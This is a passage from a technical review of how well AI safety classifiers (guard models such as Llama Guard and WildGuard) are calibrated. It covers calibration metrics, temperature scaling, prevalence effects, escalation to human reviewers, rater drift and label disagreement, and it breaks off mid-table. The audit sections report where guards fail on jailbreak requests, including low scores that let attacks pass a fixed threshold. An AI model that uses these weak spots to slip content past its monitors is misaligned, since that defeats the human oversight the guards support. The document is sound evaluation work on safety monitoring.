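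Token probabilities are much less useful when the model reasons in writing before giving a verdict. Once it has written "so this message is asking for a stolen key", it has committed to a verdict, and the label that follows is almost certain to be "unsafe", however doubtful the case was at the start. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) says the verdict token "transcribes that commitment rather than deciding it". *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) measured the effect on GPT-4o's scores for written responses. With scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of the model's distribution over possible scores averaged 0.103 without reasoning and 0.039 with it.

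The lost detail matters most to a developer who can tolerate few false alarms. Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, set thresholds that flagged 1% of harmless items. A guard model that reasoned before giving a verdict caught 10.1% of harmful items, while a smaller classifier trained only on labels caught 44.8%. The two models also differ in architecture, so reasoning may not explain the whole gap, but *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) also found that reasoning can raise accuracy while lowering recall at strict thresholds. Re-sampling the reasoning can reveal uncertainty that a single run hides, but it may not reveal much. In Na's guard model, a majority vote over re-sampled reasoning changed about 5% of verdicts.

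### Expected calibration error

To check calibration, researchers sort verdicts into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with the share of its verdicts that are correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of verdicts in each bin:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here is a made-up classifier with 1,000 verdicts:

| Confidence | Verdicts | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
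|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 50 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 50 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 100 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 100 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 700 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.056 |

ECE is 0.081. Because the classifier is overconfident in every bin, ECE equals the difference between its average confidence (90.6%) and its accuracy (82.5%). Guo and colleagues also define the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, which is 0.10 here. For guard models, *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) also reports the share of all items that the model gets wrong with more than 90% confidence. In the example, this is 7%, or 70 items, and these are the errors a human reviewer is least likely to see.

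ECE depends on the choice of bins. Suppose 50 verdicts have a confidence of 0.82 and are all correct, while another 50 have a confidence of 0.88 and only 35 are correct. In a single bin from 0.8 to 0.9, average confidence and accuracy are both 0.85, so the gap is zero. If the analyst splits that bin at 0.85, each half has a gap of 0.18. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) describes this cancellation. Very narrow bins can inflate ECE. With one verdict per bin, a perfectly calibrated classifier that always reports 80% confidence would get an ECE of about 0.32, because each bin's accuracy is either 0% or 100%.

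*A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) reports that ECE is less sensitive to the number of bins when each bin holds the same number of verdicts. The text before the answer probably matters more than the binning. When Kim and Kang compared the ECE of written and token confidence, changing that text moved the difference between the two by 0.287, while changing how they estimated ECE moved it by 0.005 to 0.027.

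A more serious weakness for safety classifiers is that ECE can hide opposite errors on harmful and harmless items by averaging them together. For example, a strict classifier might report 80% confidence every time and correctly classify 475 of 500 harmful messages and 325 of 500 harmless ones. It is right 80% of the time overall, so its ECE is zero. Yet only 73% of its 650 flags are correct, compared with 93% of its 350 passes. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* suggests examining each class's probability separately. With two labels, this means binning by p(unsafe) from 0 to 1, which puts flags and passes in separate bins and gives an ECE of 0.09.

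Hu instead splits the items by their true label, and for one model, Llama-3.1-8B, finds an ECE of 0.030 on harmful items and 0.730 on harmless ones. This split clearly shows which way a classifier errs, but even a perfectly calibrated classifier can score badly on it. The earlier toy classifier, which passes every message with 93% confidence when 7% are harmful, is perfectly calibrated, yet its ECE on the harmful messages is 0.93.

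### Brier score and log loss

Two older measures do not use bins. Let pᵢ be the classifier's probability that item i is harmful, and let yᵢ be 1 if the item is harmful and 0 if it isn't.

Brier score = (1/N) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Log loss = −(1/N) Σᵢ [yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)]

Lower is better for both, and on average a classifier gets its best score by reporting the true probability. Unlike ECE, they also reward a classifier for separating harmful messages from harmless ones. The classifier that gives every message a 7% chance of being harmful has an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.065. Suppose a second classifier gives 120 of 1,000 messages a probability of 50%, and 60 of those are harmful. It gives the other 880 a probability of 1.1%, and 10 of those are harmful. Its ECE is also zero, but its Brier score is 0.040.

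Log loss penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does. A harmful message that gets a p(unsafe) of 0.27 adds 1.3 to the total log loss before averaging, and one that gets 0.0025 adds 6.0. The same messages add 0.53 and 0.995 to the Brier total, where no item can add more than 1.

### Temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues found that modern neural networks tend to be overconfident, and suggest a reason. Training minimises log loss. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can reduce the loss further by becoming more confident. Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides the logits by a single number T:

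p(unsafe) = σ(d / T)

The developer chooses the temperature T that gives the lowest log loss on labelled examples the classifier hasn't trained on. A T above 1 reduces confidence. For example, a logit gap of 6 gives a probability of 0.998, but dividing the gap by a T of 6 lowers the probability to 0.73. A T of 6 is within the range of best temperatures for the six general-purpose models in Hu's study, which was 2.7 to 9.0.

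| Message | Logit gap | p(unsafe) before | p(unsafe) with T = 6 | Verdict, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0.998 | 0.73 | Unsafe |
| B | 3 | 0.95 | 0.62 | Unsafe |
| C | −1 | 0.27 | 0.46 | Safe |
| D | −9 | 0.0001 | 0.18 | Safe |

Dividing by a positive number can't change the sign of a gap, so no verdict changes. It can't change the order of the gaps either, so A remains the most suspicious message and C's verdict the least certain. The miss rate, false-alarm rate and AUROC stay the same. But scaling can change what a system with a fixed cut-off does. One that blocks messages scoring above 0.9 would block A and B before scaling and neither afterwards.

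With three labels, as in Qwen3Guard, temperature scaling still doesn't change the verdicts, but it can change which verdicts are more confident. Suppose the top label's logit is 2 and 20 above the other two for one message, and 3 above both for another. The second verdict is more confident at T = 1 (0.91 against 0.88) but less confident at T = 5 (0.48 against 0.59).

The method worked well on the image classifiers that Guo and colleagues tested, reducing ECE from 16.5% to 1.3% for one 110-layer network. It requires logits and labelled examples that resemble the traffic to be classified. Liu and colleagues point out that such examples are not always available for a content filter. If the interface doesn't provide the logits, a developer can still use histogram binning, an older method that replaces each score with the fraction of similarly scored predictions that were correct. In the example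 above, every written "98%" would become 90%.

Multiplying the logit gap d by a single number can only stretch or shrink confidence. If a classifier leans towards one verdict, correcting that lean takes a second number that moves all the gaps up or down. Platt scaling, from which Guo and colleagues derived their method, fits both numbers, a and b, and returns σ(a·d + b).

### Contextual calibration

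Contextual calibration estimates a classifier's bias toward one label without labeled examples. The developer runs the classifier on an input with no content, such as "N/A" or a single space, and treats any preference for one label as bias. For each real input, the developer then divides each label's probability by the probability that label received on the content-free input, and rescales the results to sum to 1.

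Suppose a blank input gets 0.8 for "safe" and 0.2 for "unsafe", and a real message gets 0.7 and 0.3. Dividing the message's probabilities by the blank's gives 0.875 and 1.5. Rescaling these to sum to 1 makes p(unsafe) 1.5 / 2.375, or 0.63, which changes the verdict from safe to unsafe. The method adds the same amount to the gap between the two logits for every message, so it preserves the order of messages by p(unsafe). But it can change verdicts, which temperature scaling never does.

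One objection to this method is that a blank message is harmless, so a guard model that calls it safe is giving the right answer. Liu and colleagues found that Llama Guard 2 gave a single space a 98.9% probability of being safe. Correcting for all of that confidence as if it were bias would raise a message's p(unsafe) from 0.02 to 0.65. In their tests, the method helped most guard models on users' requests but made several worse on model responses.

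Batch calibration, a variant, estimates the model's bias as its average prediction over a batch of real, unlabelled messages. This is risky when nearly all traffic is harmless, because a classifier should then answer "safe" most of the time, and the method would treat that as bias.

### The effect of prevalence

A classifier can be well calibrated on a test set and badly calibrated in real use just because harmful messages are rarer in real use. Precision falls for the same reason. A classifier with 90% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate has 95% precision on a balanced set, but about 1.8% when one message in 1,000 is harmful.

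The same thing happens to the confidence of a single verdict. Write the probability as odds, p / (1 − p). When prevalence moves from π to π′,

new odds = old odds × [π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)]

A calibrated score of 0.9 means the odds are 9 to 1 that the message is harmful. If the share of harmful messages falls from half to 1%, those odds are multiplied by 1/99 and become 1 to 11, a probability of about 0.08.

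| Share of messages that are harmful | Precision at 90% recall and 5% false alarms | A calibrated 0.9 from a balanced set becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 0.90 |
| 7% | 58% | 0.40 |
| 1% | 15% | 0.08 |
| 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.009 |

When the share of harmful messages drops from 50% to 1%, the log-odds that any given message is harmful drop by 4.6. Temperature scaling can't make that shift, so a temperature fitted on a balanced benchmark won't correct the model's confidence on live traffic. Subtracting 4.6 from the log-odds will, but only if the harmful messages in live traffic resemble those in the benchmark and are just less common. If they differ in kind, the developer needs labels from live traffic.

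If a miss is λ times as bad as a false alarm, a system should flag a message when its true probability of being harmful exceeds 1 / (1 + λ). With λ = 10, the cut-off is about 0.09. The message whose 0.9 has shrunk to 0.08 is just below the cut-off and should pass, but a system that used the original 0.9 would flag it.

Prevalence can also change which classifier is best. Hu computes the expected cost per message as

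cost = (1 − π) × false-alarm rate + π × λ × miss rate

A more lenient classifier than the one above might miss 40% of harmful messages but flag only 1% of harmless ones. With λ still at 10, its expected loss per message is nearly four times as high as the first classifier's when half the messages are harmful (2.0 against 0.53), but less than a third as high when one in 1,000 is harmful (0.014 against 0.051).

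### Selective risk and escalation

Many systems escalate the items the classifier is least confident about to a human or a stronger model. Coverage is the share of items the classifier still decides alone, and selective risk is the error rate on those items. To draw a risk–coverage curve, a researcher removes items step by step, starting with those of lowest confidence, and plots selective risk at each level of coverage.

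The classifier in the ECE example makes 175 errors in 1,000 verdicts. If it escalates the 300 verdicts with confidence below 0.9, it hands over 105 errors and keeps 70 among the remaining 700. Coverage is 70%, and selective risk falls from 17.5% to 10%. Escalating 300 items at random would leave it at about 17.5%, and that is the baseline to beat. Gulati and Wunder give the general relation:

selective risk = overall error rate × (1 − share of errors escalated) / (1 − share of items escalated)

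Here that is 0.175 × 0.4 / 0.7, or 10%.

If reviewers can handle only a fixed number of items, only the order of the confidence scores matters. A badly calibrated classifier can then do as well as a calibrated one because, as Gulati and Wunder point out, any strictly increasing transformation of the scores selects the same items. Calibration matters when developers instead escalate everything below a fixed confidence, such as 90%, because they need to know how often the classifier is right at that confidence. Hu's data show that a model can be better calibrated but worse at ranking items for review. OLMo-2-7B had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than Gemma-2-9B, yet escalating half the items cut its error rate only from 32% to 25%, while Gemma's fell from 17% to 8%.

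Researchers often summarize the curve by its average height, the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC). A developer who can review only 5% of items should look at that point on the curve instead. In one of Gulati and Wunder's experiments, on mathematics problems, two confidence scores had statistically indistinguishable AUROCs, but reviewing the 5% of items flagged by one score found 9.3 percentage points more of the errors than using the other.

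Coarse confidence scores also limit the choice of rejection thresholds. With Qwen3-32B's eight values, Merdjanovska and colleagues could reach 97.9% accuracy by rejecting 23.6% of the film reviews, but the next available threshold, the first to exceed 98%, rejected 39.7%. Summary scores can hide these jumps. By convention, accuracy counts as 100% once a classifier rejects everything, and drawing a straight line to that point adds improvements that no threshold achieves. When the researchers replaced straight lines with steps, measuring confidence by agreement among four samples dropped from first to last of five methods.

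Selective risk also counts a miss and a false alarm as one error each, which is misleading when harmful messages are rare. Suppose the earlier classifier, with 90% recall and a 5% false alarm rate, screens a million messages, of which 1,000 are harmful. If it escalates every message it flags, reviewers receive 900 harmful messages and 49,950 harmless ones, and the other 949,150 pass without review. Only 100 of those are harmful, so selective risk is about 0.01%, even though the classifier missed 10% of the harmful messages.

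## Studies of human raters: disagreement and drift

Escalating doubtful messages to people helps only if those people judge them more reliably than the classifier does. People also supply many of the labels that researchers use to train guard models and to evaluate every kind of classifier. Some of the best evidence on how consistently people apply a written standard comes from examinations, where trained raters mark thousands of essays or clinical performances against a scoring guide. Rater drift is a change over time in how strictly or accurately a rater applies the same standard.

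### Separating severity from difficulty

A low mark can come from a weak essay, a demanding criterion or a strict rater. The many-facet Rasch model, an extension of a model by the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, estimates all three together. Thomas Eckes explains it in a chapter of the Council of Europe's *Reference Supplement to the Manual for Relating Language Examinations* (2009). For two adjacent marks, k − 1 and k,

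ln(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − β − α − τₖ

Pₖ is the probability that the essay gets mark k, θ is the writer's proficiency, β is the difficulty of the criterion, α is the severity of the rater, and τₖ is the difficulty of reaching mark k from the mark below. θ, β, α and τₖ are in logits, so one extra logit of severity divides the odds of the higher mark by about 2.7. The method works only if the raters have essays in common, either directly or through a chain of other raters. Otherwise the model can't separate a rater's severity from the quality of the essays they marked.

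Eckes applies the model to 307 essays from an examination in German as a foreign language. Two of the examination's trained raters marked each essay, and a further rater re-marked two essays from each colleague's pile to link them all. The marks run from 2 to 5. Four of the eighteen raters show what the model adds:

| Rater | Average mark given | Severity in logits | Average mark after adjustment |
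|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3.03 | 2.40 | 3.00 |
| 14 | 3.45 | 1.83 | 3.15 |
| 10 | 3.48 | −1.02 | 3.94 |
| 07 | 4.06 | −2.24 | 4.23 |

Raters 14 and 10 gave almost the same average mark, but Rater 14 had been given better essays. After adjustment for this difference, Rater 14 was stricter by 0.8 of a mark. Even after extensive training, the strictest and most lenient raters differed by 4.64 logits, which is more than a full level of the examination and nearly a third of the whole spread among the writers.

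For a yes-or-no safety verdict the model shrinks to

ln(P(flag) / P(pass)) = h + s

where h is how harmful the message is and s is how strict the rater is. The term s does the same work as the second number in Platt scaling, moving all of a rater's verdicts in one direction. If moderators differed as much as these essay raters, a message that a middling moderator flags half the time would be flagged 91% of the time by the strictest and 9% by the most lenient.

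Severity also helps explain why some pairs of raters agree more than others. Raters 13 and 16 gave the same mark to 12 of the 20 essays they shared, for a weighted kappa (which counts near misses as partial agreement) of 0.67. Raters 13 and 03 matched on only 5 of 21, for a kappa of 0.22. Rater 03 never gave a lower mark than Rater 13, and the two put the essays in a fairly similar order, so the low kappa does not show that Rater 03 is unreliable. Raters 13 and 16 agree so well partly because they are the two strictest raters on the panel.

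The model can't determine which raters are right. It measures severity against the panel's average, so if every rater is too strict, the adjusted marks are too low and the output doesn't show it. It also gives each rater a single severity, so a moderator who is strict about weapons and lax about self-harm would come out as average. McManus, Thompson and Mollon (2006), in *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')*, applied the model to 142,030 marks from 1,259 medical examiners and warn that the software they used can't estimate interactions, such as an examiner being hard on some candidates and easy on others.

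### Measuring drift

To look for drift, researchers give each rater a separate severity αₜ for each day or session t. A day's marks may be few, so the daily estimates are noisy. Uto (2022), in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, steadies them by assuming that a rater starts each session near the severity of the last:

αₜ ~ N(αₜ₋₁, σ)

The model gives each rater their own σ, the typical size of the change in their strictness from one session to the next. It is close to zero for a steady rater and large for one who drifts. A simpler version of the model uses one time effect for the whole panel, but it misses drift in which some raters become stricter while others become more lenient.

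Individual drift of this kind is common. Congdon and McQueen (2000), in *The Stability of Rater Severity in Large-Scale Assessment Programs*, followed 16 raters who marked the writing of 8,285 schoolchildren over seven days and then re-marked work from the first day. Ten of them were significantly more or less severe on the last day than on the first. Myford and Wolfe (2009), in *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time*, used the same family of statistical models on an American examination in English literature. As the marking went on, some raters became more or less accurate, and others changed how they used the scale's categories.

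A trend in marks may come from changes in the candidates rather than in the raters. Yeates, Moult and colleagues (2022), in *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects*, used video to separate the two. At a clinical examination for medical students in England, examiners scored live candidates and, in between, recordings of other students. Some examiners saw a given recording early in their session and others saw it late. The same performances averaged 19.9 points when seen early and 18.6 when seen late, on a scale from 6 to 27. This difference of 1.3 points is small, about a third of a standard deviation, but 24% of performances in the examination were close enough to a pass mark that it could have changed the result.

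The finding is less secure than one would expect from the design. Across all live and recorded performances, scores fell by 0.06 points with each additional candidate, a drop that could be due to chance (p = 0.09). Examiners also knew which performances were recordings, though it is hard to see why that would lower only the later scores.

Earlier studies of similar examinations differ on the direction of drift. McLaughlin, Ainslie and colleagues (2009), in *The effect of differential rater function over time (DRIFT)*, found that scores rose through the session, even when they left out the first two stations, where examiners might still have been warming up. Yeates and colleagues put that rise at 0.88% per station, or almost 9% over ten stations. They also describe a study in which scores fell by about 3% between the first and last groups of candidates, and another with no general trend. None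 of the three earlier studies held the performances fixed. An organisation therefore can't apply a standard correction for tiredness or practice, and has to measure its raters to find out whether they drift.

The largest of these studies, Palermo's *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* (2022), analysed 644,670 scores that 1,329 raters gave to pupils' short answers for which experts had already set the correct mark. Average accuracy didn't change over time, but individual raters' accuracy varied considerably from day to day. Differences between raters made up only 3% of the variation in accuracy, against 22% for differences between the answers, so some answers were hard for raters in general. Palermo measured accuracy as the distance from the expert's mark in either direction, so a rater who began the season half a mark too generous and ended it half a mark too harsh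 would show no change in accuracy.

Drift also looks smaller in total scores than in individual raters. *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* followed the raters of a national English examination from 2002 to 2014 and found that a rater's severity and consistency in one year poorly predicted those in the next. Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program*, a marking company's account of its own work, puts the cumulative effect of drift at less than one point on score ranges of 432 to 582 points. The two findings are compatible because a pupil's total combines many items and raters, whose drifts partly cancel out. A moderated message often has only one reviewer, whose drift is not offset by anyone else's.

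### How well the remedies work

Examination boards check raters by hiding anchor items, answers that experts have already scored, among the ordinary work. In the programme that Palermo studied, 5% of the answers were hidden anchors, and a second rater independently marked another 15%. If a rater did poorly on either check, a supervisor audited their recent marks. The Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* lists retraining the rater, rescoring the work and dismissing the rater as possible responses.

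Of these checks, only anchors compare a rater with a fixed standard, but they are slow to reveal small changes. Suppose a moderator's false-alarm rate rises from 10% to 15%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5% significance level, a supervisor needs about 680 harmless anchors before the change and as many after it. If one message in twenty is an anchor, the moderator has to review about 13,600 messages in each period, even if all the anchors are harmless. The average rater in Palermo's study scored 485 anchors in the entire season. Statistical screening also has trouble detecting small changes. Wolfe, Moulder and Myford, in *Detecting differential rater functioning over time (DRIFT)*, added drift to simulated marks and searched for it with a Rasch model. They had a better than even chance of detecting practice and fatigue effects only when the effects were very large.

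Re-marking old work can catch a change that both raters share, which independent second ratings miss despite costing more. In *The Effect of Year-to-Year Rater Variation on IRT Linking*, a study of a statewide test, the second year's marks became comparable with the first year's only after the first year's papers were re-scored. The papers had not changed, so any difference between the old and new marks had to come from the marking. A platform could run the same check by mixing last year's messages into this year's queue.

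Training has a mixed record. *Training and Maintaining System-Wide Reliability in Outcome Management* retested 315 practitioners who rate the everyday functioning of young people in mental health care. Their total scores correlated with the criterion scores at 0.990 just after training, 0.989 a year later and 0.986 after three years, when 193 of them took the test. These correlations measure only whether scores rise and fall together, so they would not reveal that a practitioner had started adding ten points to every case. The chapter for the Council of Europe reviews studies that measured how severely raters score. It concludes that raters remain far from interchangeable even after extensive training, and that personal feedback does little to change that. It adds that pressure to agree can lead raters to settle on superficial features that are easy to agree about.

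The last resort is to correct the ratings afterward by subtracting each rater's estimated severity. *Adjustments for rater effects in performance assessment* tested three such corrections in simulations where half or three quarters of the possible ratings were missing. All three consistently came closer to the true scores than plain averaging did.

Raters' stringency can change over time, however. *An Examination of Rater Drift Within a Generalizability Theory Framework* (Harik, Clauser and colleagues, 2009) tested corrections for stringency on the clinical skills examination for American doctors. The estimates of stringency became much less useful over the following months, and in some cases applying them eventually did more harm than good. Suppose a rater was one logit too strict in January. Once the rater is less than half a logit too strict, adding one logit makes the marks less accurate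 than leaving them uncorrected.

### Agreement on safety labels

People who label unsafe content often lack what essay raters have, a detailed scoring guide and a board with authority to settle the right mark, and their agreement is modest. For *BeaverTails* (2023), a set of questions and chatbot answers, Ji, Liu and colleagues report that annotators agreed about 82% of the time on whether an answer was safe. They agreed only about 61% of the time on which of two answers was less harmful, where guessing would give 50%.

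Han, Rao and colleagues (2024) had three people label each item in the test set for *WildGuard*, the guard model that answers three fixed questions. Fleiss' kappa was 0.72 for whether the assistant had refused, 0.55 for whether the request was harmful and 0.50 for whether the response was harmful. This order makes sense because a refusal is visible in the text, while harm depends on what someone might do with the answer. Both harm figures are below the 0.67 that content analysts want even for tentative conclusions. The items included many disguised and borderline requests, so labellers would probably agree more often on everyday traffic.

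Three labels per item can show that people disagree, but they reveal little about who disagrees with whom. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) built the *DICES Dataset* to study those differences. In one part, 123 people from a demographically balanced American pool rated each of 350 conversations with a chatbot. In the other, 60 to 70 people from the United States and India rated each of 990. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, fitted a statistical model to both sets of ratings and found that verdicts varied with combinations of ethnicity and gender, most clearly among South Asian and East Asian women. Raters of every ethnic group responded to the severity of harm in a conversation, but South Asian and Indigenous raters responded more strongly. Random carelessness would not produce these differences between demographic groups.

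### Error and legitimate disagreement

Labellers sometimes disagree because one of them has made an error, such as missing the word "not" and flagging a harmless message, which they would recognise on a second look. Labellers who read the same message carefully may also disagree, sometimes because the policy is incomplete. For example, "Specialized Advice" without a definition supports either verdict on the comment about investing in gold. In other cases the policy is clear enough but requires a judgement, such as whether a joke is demeaning, on which people with different experience reasonably differ.

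Researchers can partly separate the causes of disagreement between labellers. Blind re-rating, in which labellers unknowingly judge the same message again, can expose carelessness. If a sharper definition makes two labellers agree, the policy was unclear. If they still disagree after both checks, and in the same way from message to message, they are applying different standards.

The remedies used in examinations suit only some of this disagreement. A company that owns its policy can rule that the gold comment is a violation, add it to the anchor items and retrain raters who allow it. But a severity correction applied to the DICES ratings would treat a group's greater sensitivity as bias and replace it with the average of whoever happened to be in the pool. That is reasonable for deciding how a particular company's rule applies, but much less so for judging whether a chatbot's answer would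 harm the people who read it.

### Limits on measured accuracy

Suppose first that every message has a right answer, and that a share e of the reference labels is wrong. If a classifier's true accuracy is a, and its mistakes are unrelated to the mistakes in the labels, its measured accuracy is

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

A classifier's measured score counts the messages that the classifier and the labels both get right, plus those that both get wrong. With 10% of labels wrong, a perfect classifier scores 90%, one that is right 95% of the time scores 86%, and one that is right 90% of the time scores 82%. The last two differ by five points in true accuracy but only four in measured score, so a test needs more items to establish which is better.

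The agreement figures give a rough estimate of e. If two labellers each err at random on a share e of messages, they agree on 1 − 2e(1 − e) of them. Agreement of 82% then implies that each is wrong about 10% of the time. On a balanced set, kappa equals (1 − 2e)², so a kappa of 0.50 implies an error rate of nearly 15% for each labeller. A majority vote of three would cut that to about 6%. This is optimistic because a vote can't remove an error that most of the voters share, and labellers tend to have trouble with the same messages, as Palermo's raters did with the same answers.

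Errors in the reference labels lower a perfect classifier's measured F1 score more when harmful messages are rare. Suppose 70 of 1,000 messages are harmful, and the labels miss 10% of the harmful messages and wrongly mark 2% of the harmless ones as unsafe. The labels are 97% accurate. A perfect classifier flags all 70 harmful messages, but only 63 of those are labeled unsafe, along with about 19 harmless ones. Its measured precision is 0.90, its recall 0.77 and its F1 0.83. Two classifiers with F1 scores of 0.82 and 0.83 on such a set could therefore be anything from slightly flawed to perfect.

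A classifier can beat the ceiling only by making the same mistakes as the labels, which can favour guard models over prompted generalists. Suppose a labelling team wrongly flags 5% of messages, all of them heated but harmless arguments. A guard model trained on the team's labels learns to flag such arguments too, and scores 100% on a test set that the same team labelled. A prompted generalist that applies the written policy perfectly scores 95%. The guard model's advantage comes from copying the team's severity, and could vanish or reverse on labels from another team.

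The opposite bias arises when a general-purpose model helps to clean the labels. Han and colleagues ran a prompted GPT-4 over the *WildGuard* test set and checked by hand the items where its label differed from the human one. This finds many mistakes, but nobody rechecks the items that GPT-4 and the labellers both got wrong. The remaining errors are therefore disproportionately ones that GPT-4 shares, so its score on that test will tend to be too high.

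### Limits on measured calibration

Wrong labels also distort calibration. A classifier that is right 99% of the time and reports 99% confidence is well calibrated. But if 10% of the labels used to test it are wrong at random, its measured accuracy is about 89%, so it appears overconfident by ten points. Temperature scaling fitted to those labels would lower its confidence to match, making it underconfident.

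When raters legitimately disagree, the right confidence for a classifier depends on how the researchers built the label. Suppose 70% of a large pool of raters would call a message unsafe. If one rater drawn at random from the pool supplies the reference label, a calibrated classifier should give "unsafe" a probability of 0.70. If the label is instead a majority vote, the probability should be 0.78 with three raters, 0.92 with eleven, and practically 1 with a hundred. Even the best classifier will disagree with the label on about 30% of such messages when a single rater supplies it, but on almost none when a hundred raters vote.

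Expected calibration error (ECE) is hard to interpret without knowing how many people labelled each item and how their votes were combined into one label. Datasets that publish individual votes, such as DICES, let others compare a classifier's probability with the share of raters who called the message unsafe. If 70% of raters call a message unsafe, a classifier that reports 0.7 then scores better than one that reports 0.99.

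## Calibration audits of general-purpose models and guard models

Published calibration audits usually compare a classifier's output with one final label per item, so some of the miscalibration they report comes from the labels. Many also cover only guard models or only general-purpose models. The largest audit of guard models, for example, includes no general-purpose models, but it shows how far a purpose-trained classifier's confidence can be trusted.

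### Nine guard models on twelve datasets

Liu and colleagues ran nine guard models on twelve public datasets. Seven datasets contain users' requests and four contain model responses. The twelfth, from HarmBench, contains jailbreaks, which are requests disguised to get past a model's safety training, and the responses they drew. Six of the guards classify both requests and responses, and three classify only responses. The table, which excludes the jailbreaks, gives each guard's average ECE in per cent as released and after two corrections, temperature scaling and contextual calibration.

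| Guard model | Requests | Scaled | Contextual | Responses | Scaled | Contextual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 14.4 | 14.0 | 24.1 | 18.8 | 18.3 | 20.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1 | 16.1 | 15.4 | 24.0 | 22.0 | 30.6 |
| Aegis, permissive | 22.0 | 21.7 | 21.8 | 19.4 | 18.9 | 20.0 |
| Aegis, defensive | 22.7 | 22.8 | 21.7 | 26.1 | 24.2 | 19.0 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9 | 22.2 | 20.0 | 23.2 | 20.5 | 30.2 |
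| Llama Guard | 28.5 | 26.3 | 25.8 | 22.7 | 19.4 | 19.1 |
| MD-Judge | – | – | – | 11.4 | 14.5 | 33.3 |
| HarmBench-Mistral | – | – | – | 17.8 | 14.6 | 26.5 |
| HarmBench-Llama | – | – | – | 28.0 | 26.2 | 38.4 |

WildGuard had the lowest average ECE on requests, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest on responses, at 11.4%. In their conference slides, Liu and colleagues call any ECE above 10% poor, and every average in the table exceeds that. ECE also varied widely between datasets. WildGuard's was 4.4% on one set of requests and 33.8% on another.

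WildGuard's lead on requests depends on which datasets are averaged. Two of the seven contain only harmful requests, and a guard that flags readily will look well calibrated on those. Without them, WildGuard's average rises to 18.1%, and the permissive version of Aegis, a guard from NVIDIA, has the lowest, at 15.5%.

A classifier that claims 100% confidence every time has an ECE equal to its error rate, and overconfidence alone can't push ECE any higher. On the paper's jailbreak requests, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% but an ECE of 34.9%. An F1 that high means that at most 13.4% of its verdicts were wrong, so overconfidence can explain at most 13.4 points of the ECE. If both figures describe the same verdicts, the other 21 points or more come from verdicts that were right more often than WildGuard's confidence implied. That would mean it recognised most of the attacks but gave many of them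 fairly low scores. A system that blocks only messages scoring above 90% would let many of those through.

The other five guards did worse on jailbreak requests, with ECEs from 40% to 69%. Length doesn't seem to be the cause, since Llama Guard's ECE was between 66% and 77% for short, medium and long attacks. All six guards that classify both requests and responses were much better calibrated on the responses to these attacks than on the attacks. Llama Guard 2's ECE, for example, was 60% on the attacks and 24% on the responses. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because jailbreaks differ more from the guards' training data than the responses do.

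Calibration on responses also varied with the model that wrote them. Llama Guard 2's ECE was 5.8% on responses from Qwen and 39.4% on those from Zephyr, another open model. Some of that spread is noise, because each group had only 33 to 69 responses, divided into up to 15 confidence bins. All nine guards scored 0% on responses from GPT-4, which mostly refused the attacks in plain terms.

Some guards also classify the request when they should classify the response. Llama Guard 3 gave a blank response a 63% chance of being safe after a harmless request and a 16% chance after a harmful one. *Safety Reconstructed* reports a similar test with 250 real, safe responses, each paired once with a harmless request and once with a harmful one. With the harmful request, the share of responses flagged rose 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard and 31 for WildGuard. The share barely changed for ShieldGemma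 and NemoGuard, guards from Google and NVIDIA that use separate templates for requests and responses.

### Correcting the guards' confidence

Liu and colleagues fitted each guard's temperature on XSTest, a set of 450 requests in which the harmless ones resemble harmful ones, and used that temperature on every other dataset. This barely helped on requests, but on responses it lowered average ECE for eight of the nine guards, usually by one to three points. The ninth, MD-Judge, was one of the few guards that weren't overconfident before the adjustment, and its ECE rose from 11.4% to 14.5%.

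Temperature scaling works better when the temperature is fitted on data similar to the test data. For Llama Guard 3 on requests from the WildGuard test set, a temperature fitted on XSTest reduced ECE only from 20.5% to 20.4%, while one fitted on 100 labelled examples from the matching training set reduced it to 16.4%. The remaining error is large, probably because the guard is biased towards "safe" on that dataset (it misses 35% of harmful requests and flags only 4% of harmless ones), and a temperature can't correct that bias.

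Liu and colleagues recommend contextual calibration for requests because it needs no labels and lowered average ECE for five of the six guards. But it does this largely by moving scores towards "unsafe", which is bound to help on datasets with no harmless items. Llama Guard 3's ECE fell from 8.8% to 4.5% on HarmBench's undisguised requests, which are all harmful, but rose from 13.9% to 28.3% on OpenAI's moderation dataset, which is mostly harmless. On the five datasets that contain both harmful and harmless requests, contextual calibration lowered average ECE for only two of the six guards, the original Llama Guard and the defensive Aegis. A platform whose traffic is nearly all harmless should expect calibration to get worse.

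### The same guards in a second audit

*Safety Reconstructed* covers some of the same guards and datasets, and its ECE figures are much lower:

| Guard model and dataset | ECE in Liu and colleagues | ECE in *Safety Reconstructed* |
|---|---|---|
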